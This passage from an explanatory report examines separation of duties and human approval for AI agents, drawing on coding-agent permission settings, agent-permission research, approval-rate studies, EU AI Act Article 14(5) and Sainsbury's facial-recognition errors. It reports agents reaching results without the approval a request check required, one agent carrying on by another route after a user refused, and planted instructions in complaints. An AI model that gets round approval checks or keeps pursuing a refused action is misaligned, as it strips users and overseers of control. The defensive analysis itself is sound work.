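| Gemini Yolo with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.99 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.09 |
| Gemini Plan with model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.95 |

Despite its name, Codex's Full Access setting raises the number of possible outcomes only from 597 to 599. The larger change is that the assistant can bring about all of the outcomes alone, up from 53 per cent, so a user who picks Full Access gives up the right to refuse.

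OpenCode's Plan setting blocks the agent's ordinary way of editing files but leaves other ways to reach the same results. Plan and Build therefore match on all 599 outcomes, and neither ever needs the user. Gemini's Plan setting removes the tool that most outcomes depend on, which cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76. When a user refuses a single request, the agent may also have other ways to reach the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one who refused several requests, watched the agent carry on by another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

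Gemini's optional model review adds a second AI model that must agree before most actions go ahead. With it on, 541 of the 552 outcomes in the three fuller settings need one more party, though all of them remain possible. The effect is clearest in Yolo, which hardly ever asks the user. In that setting, the assistant can bring about 545 outcomes alone, but only 11 when the second model reviews its actions.

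Chen and colleagues also distinguish request checks, which decide whether to allow each request, from resource limits such as sandboxes, which restrict what a running program can reach. They found that agents in Codex and OpenCode could get some results without the approval that a request check was supposed to require. Approval remained necessary only where a sandbox blocked the agent. They reported this privately to both developers and left the full steps out of the paper. An approval step built into an app for a Matter lock is also only a request check.

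For a building, the average m̄ could mislead. Suppose the three outcomes on the list are sending a work order, issuing a door code and closing the order. If the manager must agree only to the code, m̄ is (1 + 2 + 1)/3 ≈ 1.33. If the manager must agree to the order and the closure but not the code, m̄ is (2 + 1 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.67. The second arrangement scores better, although it lets the agent open the flat alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a convention and that users could choose others. A landlord should probably look at m(x) for the door code before any average.

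Even that number is an upper limit, because any route the researchers missed could lower the number of parties needed but not raise it. The measure also counts every required reviewer as a full party, however careless or similar to the first agent. It would count Project Vend's AI chief executive as a full second party to the decisions it had to approve, although the AI approved most of what it saw.

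### Adding agents can copy authority

A second agent may be able to do alone what the first agent could do alone, which Chen and colleagues call replication, or its agreement may become necessary, which they call separation. A diagram would show two agents in either case, but the scores differ. Under replication, both agents score 1 for the outcome and m(x) stays at 1, while under separation each scores 1/2 and m(x) rises to 2.

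The helpers that the coding tools create can mostly do as much alone as the assistant that created them. A Codex assistant can start further assistants, each with the same score as the original, 0.764 in Ask and 1.000 in Full Access. In OpenCode, even the helper meant for exploring code can bring about all 537 possible outcomes alone. Gemini's helpers vary more: one matches the main assistant in most settings, another can only read, and a third, which answers questions about the tool itself, can bring about none of the outcomes.

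Copying and dividing have opposite effects on security. Suppose that a misleading complaint deceives an agent one time in a hundred, that two agents both read it, and that their mistakes are independent. If either agent can issue a door code, the chance that the complaint produces one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.02,

or about double the risk with one agent. A landlord who adds a night-shift agent with the day agent's permissions therefore makes a wrongly issued code more likely, whereas requiring both agents to agree would make it less likely.

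Some reviewers can also act alone. In Codex's Auto setting, a model replaces the user as approver for the 279 outcomes that need approval. The model can also bring about 134 outcomes alone, most of which involve only reading. Its score of 0.457 combines the two roles. A building's approving agent would be in a similar position if it could view the cameras to check a request.

An agent can create helper agents with fewer permissions than its own. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) proposes creating a new agent for each task, giving it only the information and permissions the task needs, and discarding it afterwards. *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes a system built at Amazon in which an agent may grant permissions to the agents it creates, but never to itself. At creation, a new agent's permissions cannot exceed its creator's, and the software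 refuses a request for more instead of trimming it. The team wrote computer-checked proofs of these rules, though it argues rather than proves that all the system's checks work together.

The rule stops an agent from widening its own access, directly or through a child agent. An agent that can issue door codes could still create ten children that can issue them too, so L3M has further rules that divide duties. A second model judges risky actions. Unlike the reviewer in Codex, it has no tools, so it can object to an action but can't carry one out.

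L3M can also keep text from strangers away from the agent that has the permissions. In the paper's example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write. A small program passes each report to a temporary agent with no permissions, asks it one question, and returns only "yes", "no" or "unclear". A planted instruction can affect the sorting agent only through the choice among these three words, which carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information. For repair complaints, the same method could keep a hidden instruction to open a different flat from reaching the agent with the permissions. It wouldn't expose an invented leak, since the temporary agent would correctly answer that the complaint describes a plumbing fault.

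### A planner, a gate, an executor and an auditor

*AuthorityLens* measures whose agreement a system needs but not how much harm the requirement prevents. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested that directly. (Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher, is not the Huihao Jing who worked on *AuthorityLens*.) In its design, a planner drafts an action, a gate decides whether to allow it, an executor carries out only what the gate has allowed, and an auditor reviews the log. These four roles match the proposing, approving, acting and checking in a repair.

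The gate is ordinary software with 17 fixed rules. The agent cannot change the gate, the rules or the log. Each approval covers one exact action and works only once.

Jing ran 313 cases, some legitimate and some harmful, through several versions of the system.

| | Agent acts directly | Four roles | Four roles and a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that succeeded | 98.3% | 30.8% | 7.7% |
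| Legitimate tasks refused | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |

The last column represents nine successes out of 117 harmful actions in the first row and six refusals out of 54 legitimate tasks in the second. With so few refusals, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 22 per cent.

Dividing the roles stopped about two-thirds of the harmful actions. The operating-system sandbox then stopped three-quarters of the rest, and Jing warns against crediting that gain to the four roles. A sandbox is a form of least privilege and involves no second party, so the experiment supports using the two principles together more than separation of duties alone.

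All the refusals of legitimate tasks also occurred when the sandbox was in use, because the sandbox and the gate had different limits. The gate approved six tasks that the sandbox then blocked. The same kind of mismatch would keep a plumber out if the office approved a visit for Tuesday morning but the lock accepted codes only after noon.

The gate sometimes refers an action to a person, and the headline figures count every such action as approved. A careful human approver could therefore have reduced the 7.7 per cent further.

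Jing also tested three language models without a gate, instructing them to require approval before anything dangerous and then having them judge a sample of the cases. Together they let through 78 per cent of the dangerous operations, again counting a request for confirmation as permission. When a model judged the same case five times, all five answers agreed only 49 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model. This is good evidence for Christodorescu and colleagues' view that the check belongs outside the model.

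The experiment has one author, who also designed the system and wrote the cases, and it ran on one computer. The 7.7 per cent comes from a simulation of the sandbox. A rerun of some cases with the real sandbox gave 7.6 per cent, but the harmful actions that succeeded were not the ones the simulation had predicted.

Jing did not test collusion between agents, although the paper quotes an industry analysis warning that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". Jing's gate applies fixed rules, which an agent can't change by persuasion, so this omission matters less than it would for a system in which one model approves another's requests.

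### How often people approve

The user's right to refuse in Codex's Ask setting is useful only if the user sometimes refuses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

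Many users also turn off permission requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that people give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. This could reflect growing trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals could also come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

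Most requests are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI has replaced the human approver in one Codex setting with a separate agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that sessions in this setting stop for a person about 200 times less often, and OpenAI puts the agent's approval rate at around 99 per cent, higher than the rate for Claude Code's users. If one request in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer and one who refuses one request in a hundred at random could both approve 99 per cent. To tell them apart, someone has to submit requests known to be bad.

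In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on.

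The company was arguing for its own automatic check, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own work was at risk. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that the check is better than constant approvals but points out that it missed 11 per cent.

The testers would have added little to the automatic check, as they caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. A person and a model seem to overlook some of the same things, as two models do, although this could mean that some commands are harder to recognise as dangerous.

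*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people outside the software industry refused more often. In a simulation, 113 people supervised an assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

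| Who decided | Approval rate for requests beyond the task |
|---|---|
| The participant approved or refused every action | 40.3% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 46.1% |
| The participant set rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 66.8% |

Setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection, partly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and so left most decisions for later. When the requests came, they approved two-thirds of them. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already been careful. Yan compared whole designs and did not isolate a cause, and some participants in the last group joined after random assignment had ended. Still, a landlord who lets residents choose "ask me" for repair visits shouldn't assume they will examine each request.

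The wording of a request probably matters as well. Claude Code users refuse only 3 per cent of permission requests, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, while a permission request often shows a technical command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that inadequate human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request didn't explain what would happen. A request to let a named plumber into 4B on Tuesday between ten and noon is much easier to judge than a line of code, but nobody seems to have measured how often people would refuse improper requests of this kind.

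L3M reduces the number of requests by sending an action to review only if the software can't undo it and no permission has limited its reach in advance. A person hears about the action only if the agent and the reviewing model still disagree after discussing it. For doors, the result would depend on how narrow the permission is. An agent with permission to issue codes for one flat during one two-hour visit could reasonably go ahead, because a person has in effect approved the visit. An agent with permission for every flat in the building would also skip review, because its reach is limited too, even though nobody would have considered whether the plumber should enter flat 4B.

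## Rules for AI: two people for a camera match, and guidance on agents

From December 2027, European Union law will require two people to verify a face match before a shop or landlord acts on it. The rule applies only to systems that identify people from a distance, so it does not cover agents that book repairs or issue door codes. Guidance for those agents is mostly voluntary. In August 2026, a London supermarket sent away an innocent customer after a facial-recognition alert, although two people should already have checked the match.

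### What Article 14(5) requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under paragraph 5, the deployer (the organisation using the system) may not take any action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

An AI agent can't be one of the two people required for a camera match, because the paragraph specifies natural persons. NIST's dual-authorization control doesn't specify whether an agent can be one of the two. The word "separately" suggests that each person must examine the match, so a manager who agrees only because a colleague already has would probably not count. But the paragraph allows the second person to know what the first one thought before answering.

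Article 14 lets a system's maker build oversight into the software or specify steps for the deployer to carry out. A written procedure would be easier to ignore than software that held back every match until two people had confirmed it.

The two-person rule covers remote biometric identification. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17*, a law firm's copy of an explanatory note to the EU AI Act, describes this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The Act excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, including for entry to a building. A biometric reader that a resident looks into to open the street door would therefore normally be exempt, but a lobby camera that compared everyone who passed with a list of banned visitors would not.

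Suppose an AI agent receives that camera's matches and can also cancel door codes. It could not cancel a visitor's code based on a match until two people had verified it. Article 14(5) would not stop the agent from issuing a code for flat 4B, or from noting when the resident goes out, if it did so without biometric identification.

### The police exception and the delay to 2027

Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum work is exempt from the two-person requirement only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The exemption extends to people acting on behalf of the police, but a shop protecting its own stock would not normally qualify.

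The Act separately restricts live use by police. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, that restriction applies only when a system identifies people remotely, in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. A supermarket's own system isn't used for law enforcement, so the two-person rule is more relevant to shops and landlords.

Police can argue that a dangerous suspect may be gone before a second officer checks the match. But the exception removes a safeguard where a mistake can do the most harm. *Risk vs. Reward*, an article in *Security Management*, the magazine of the security professionals' association ASIS International, notes that facial recognition has higher error rates for Black and dark-skinned people and has led to false arrests.

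The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind but left Article 14 unchanged. The amending regulation also exempts systems already on the market or in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private landlord who installs a lobby camera in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without two verifiers. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether a new face-matching model, delivered as a routine update, counts as a significant change.

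### A customer sent away in Dulwich

A mistake at a British supermarket is a useful test of Article 14(5), although the rule will not apply there because Britain is outside the EU. On 6 August 2026 Matt Arnold was at a self-service checkout in a Sainsbury's in Dulwich, south London, waiting for a member of staff to approve his alcohol. He had already scanned his shopping and his loyalty card. Two managers instead told him that they could not serve him because of an incident earlier in the week, according to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*. Arnold told BBC London that a member of staff said the AI had identified him. Sainsbury's apologised the next day, and the store stopped using the system while the company investigated.

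The system, Facewatch, alerts staff when someone with a record of theft, violence or abuse enters a participating shop. Grocery Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026) reported that it was running in 55 Sainsbury's stores in July and that the company planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas.

Facewatch told SecurityBrief UK that two algorithms check each match and a person then verifies it before the store gets an alert. Facewatch says it recruits "super recognisers" for this work. Sainsbury's says a trained manager then reviews every match. Two people at two companies should therefore have checked the alert before anyone spoke to Arnold. Article 14(5) does not require both verifiers to work for the deployer, so this arrangement might already satisfy it if both had the required training and authority.

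Both companies blame the store's staff, but neither has explained what the staff did wrong. Facewatch says it sent a correct alert and the retailer made a mistake in how it "handled and communicated" it. However, Monitor's *Samodejno prepoznavanje obrazov kupca v veleblagovnici po krivem obtožilo tatvine* (2026), a Slovenian report, says Arnold saw a large red circle by his face on a camera screen on his way out, and management later told him the system had misidentified him. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, in *BBC* (2026), also describes him as "wrongly flagged". The companies have an interest in defending the product, which the campaigners oppose, so neither side's description settles whether the alert was correct. The UK's data-protection regulator does not appear to have commented publicly on the case.

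### Whether a second verifier would have caught it

At least three explanations fit some of the published statements, and a second verifier would help in some of them but not others.

| What may have happened | What two people comparing the faces would find | Would they prevent the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The alert concerned another customer, and staff approached Arnold | The faces in the alert match | Only if one of them also compared the alert with Arnold |
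| The system confused Arnold with someone on the list | Two people who look alike | Probably, unless the resemblance was very close |
| Somebody had put Arnold's face on the list by mistake | The faces match because both are his | No |

Nobody has reported that the third explanation is true, but "a correct alert" would be consistent with it. The companies' statements also fit the first, and Sainsbury's staff had made that kind of mistake before. Earlier in 2026, three employees told Warren Rajah to leave the Elephant and Castle store. They had misread an alert, and Facewatch had no alert or record associated with him, according to Digital Watch's *Sainsbury’s ejects shopper after facial recognition misidentification*. To find this out, Rajah had to send Facewatch photos of himself and his passport.

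Three employees took part in removing Rajah, but they didn't make three separate checks. One person probably picked him out and the others trusted that choice. Article 14(5) might not have helped, because it concerns the system's identification. Two people could correctly confirm that a known offender had entered the shop, and a colleague could still walk up to the wrong man.

The second check would be better done just before the confrontation, by someone who can compare the alert with the person in front of them. Under the College of Policing's guidance for British police, the officer who would approach the person assesses the alert, with the system operator's help if needed, and considers the person, the system and the surroundings. That officer is more likely than somebody at a screen to notice that the suspect has different clothes or is much taller.

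For businesses, the ICO's *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*, guidance from the UK regulator, requires any human input to be active and to have a meaningful influence on the outcome. In its example, it is enough for one member of staff at a concert to review matches before anyone stops a visitor. Sainsbury's nominally had more than one check, so what the checks compared probably mattered more than how many there were.

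Sainsbury's quotes an accuracy figure of 99.98 per cent, but this does not show how often customers face this treatment, because Facewatch measures accuracy before an alert reaches the shop. On the companies' own account, the mistakes with Arnold and Rajah happened afterwards, so neither would count against the figure. Facewatch sent 55,462 alerts across all its clients in May 2026. If 0.02 per cent of them were wrong, that would be about 11, excluding any later mistakes.

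### NIST asks how to tell agents apart

A rule against one agent both writing a work order and issuing the door code works only if the lock's software can tell which agent is making the request. NIST asked companies and researchers how to identify agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026). The questions include what information an agent's identity must contain, how to issue and revoke the agent's keys, and whether the identity should be fixed or last only for one task.

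The last of these questions matters most for separation of duties. A repair agent that got a new identity for each step could approve its own work order. Fixed identities avoid this, but stolen credentials then stay usable for longer. One solution is to use temporary identities and record who is behind each one.

Kundan Kolhe, who leads product strategy for AI agents at the identity company Okta, describes a credential along these lines in *AI Security* (Kolhe, 2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance. The credential identifies the person who delegated the task, the agent carrying it out and the one operation the agent may perform. For physical equipment, it would expire after five to 60 minutes. A building's software could then refuse an approval from a second agent working for the same person as the first. This check is close to Sandhu's test for separate programs.

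NIST's paper (2026) also includes questions about authorisation, audit records, prompt injection and how to ensure that nobody can later deny an action. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST plans a demonstration project. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and is still taking feedback. For now, landlords can draw on the project for good questions to ask vendors, but it sets no requirements they can enforce.

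NIST is also preparing "control overlays" for AI, which adapt its catalogue of safeguards to particular kinds of system. Its plans include overlays for single agents and groups of agents, but the outline available for download covers predictive AI. An overlay for groups of agents could settle whether an agent may serve as one of the two approvers under dual authorization, and whether two agents built on the same model count as separate.

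### Advice for people who run cameras and doors

The ASIS magazine article deals more directly with building security. It describes agents that sort incidents, clear false alarms and check access events without waiting for a person. Verkada sells one such agent for cameras. If an intruder ignores a recorded warning, the agent can compose a message to them, perhaps mentioning a detail such as a black backpack, and then trigger an alarm or notify the police on its own.

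Such an agent can detect an incident, judge it and respond. If it clears a false alarm, nobody else may ever see that alarm, whereas at a nuclear plant someone else would. Article 14(5) would seemingly not apply to the intruder with the backpack, because the agent describes the person without identifying them. In that case, a landlord could choose to have somebody confirm the call to the police, but Article 14(5) would not require it.

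Sam Tyner-Monroe of the law and consulting firm Manatt tells Security Management that organisations should control what an agent is authorised to do, decide how independently it may act, and be able to see what it is doing, which requires a time-stamped audit log. Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer at ZwillGen, suggests starting with an agent that has very few tools and permissions and no very sensitive data. This advice is sound on least privilege and audit, but it doesn't cover which permissions one agent should never hold together. A small first project can also grow, and each added permission may look harmless by itself.

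| Guidance | What it asks for | Does it bind anyone? | Locks or cameras? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law on face matches | Two people verify a match before anyone acts on it | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Systems that recognise people remotely, such as cameras |
| US paper on agent identity | Answers about identifying, authorising and auditing agents | No | Mainly about business computer systems |
| US control overlays | Safeguards adapted to each kind of AI system | Guidelines, with those for agents still planned | Not among the proposed uses |
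| ASIS magazine article | Limited permissions and autonomy, with visible actions | No | Cameras and access events |
| Okta manager's article | Narrow, short-lived permissions and human approval for high stakes | No | Mostly industrial equipment, with a home-device example |

The EU's July amendments also include "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The code helps authorities record what an assessor is qualified to examine, but it sets no rules for dividing an agent's permissions.

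### Checks that become a formality

A second check does little if the person approves without looking, as most of Anthropic's testers did when a dangerous command appeared among ordinary requests. Having to decide quickly makes this more likely. Facewatch's chief executive says alerts arrive within four seconds, down from an average of nine in January, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*. If those four seconds include the human review, the reviewer has time to reject an obvious mismatch but little time to consider whether the person belongs on the list.

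The EU AI Act addresses this partly by setting requirements for the verifiers, and partly by making the system's supplier help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. But awareness does little to stop people from approving matches out of habit. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often verifiers refuse, or to test them with matches known to be false, though a careful organization could do both. The Act does make refusing a match easier than approving it, because overseers must be able to disregard the system's output and acting on a match requires two people.

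Allen, a technology governance adviser quoted in the ASIS article, thinks "a human in the loop" is not enough alone. Companies should decide where the person steps in, why there, and on what criteria. For a face match, the criteria could include whether the alert matches the person on the shop floor, which the staff who removed Rajah apparently failed to check properly.

Kolhe would instead reduce the number of reviews. He argues that people cannot examine thousands of decisions a minute, so software should enforce fixed limits and refer only exceptional cases to a person. His employer sells products that control such permissions, but his argument suits an agent adjusting water pressure. It works less well for face matches, because no fixed limit can detect that the man at the checkout has been misidentified. Kolhe cites Article 14's general duty of oversight in support, but paragraph 5 of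 that article still requires two people to confirm each match before a deployer acts on it.

The workload for shops would be modest. If a second person had spent 30 seconds on each of Facewatch's alerts in May, the total would have been about 462 hours. Facewatch says it serves thousands of stores, and if there were 2,000, each would have spent about 14 minutes on these checks that month. It would be harder to have a second trained person available when an alert arrives, especially late at night.

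That delay could matter if the person entering has attacked staff before. *We must put safety first in our stores* (Sainsbury's, 2026) cites a union survey in which more than half of shopworkers had been threatened, and reports a 46 per cent fall in theft, aggression and similar incidents in the company's trial stores. Article 14(5) has no emergency exception for shops, but it restricts only what a deployer does because of the identification, so a guard who sees someone swing a bottle can act on that at once. It is less clear whether quietly warning a colleague about an unverified match would count as an action.

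Supporters of faster AI responses often cite the Louvre robbery of October 2025, in which thieves took crown jewels worth more than $100 million in under seven minutes. A camera recorded the break-in, but the control room had too few screens, and guards took up to eight minutes to switch to the right feed. Police arrived 30 seconds after the thieves had left. The guards lost that time finding the feed, not waiting for approval, so an agent that put the right camera on their screen could have saved several minutes even if it had no power to lock a door or call the police.
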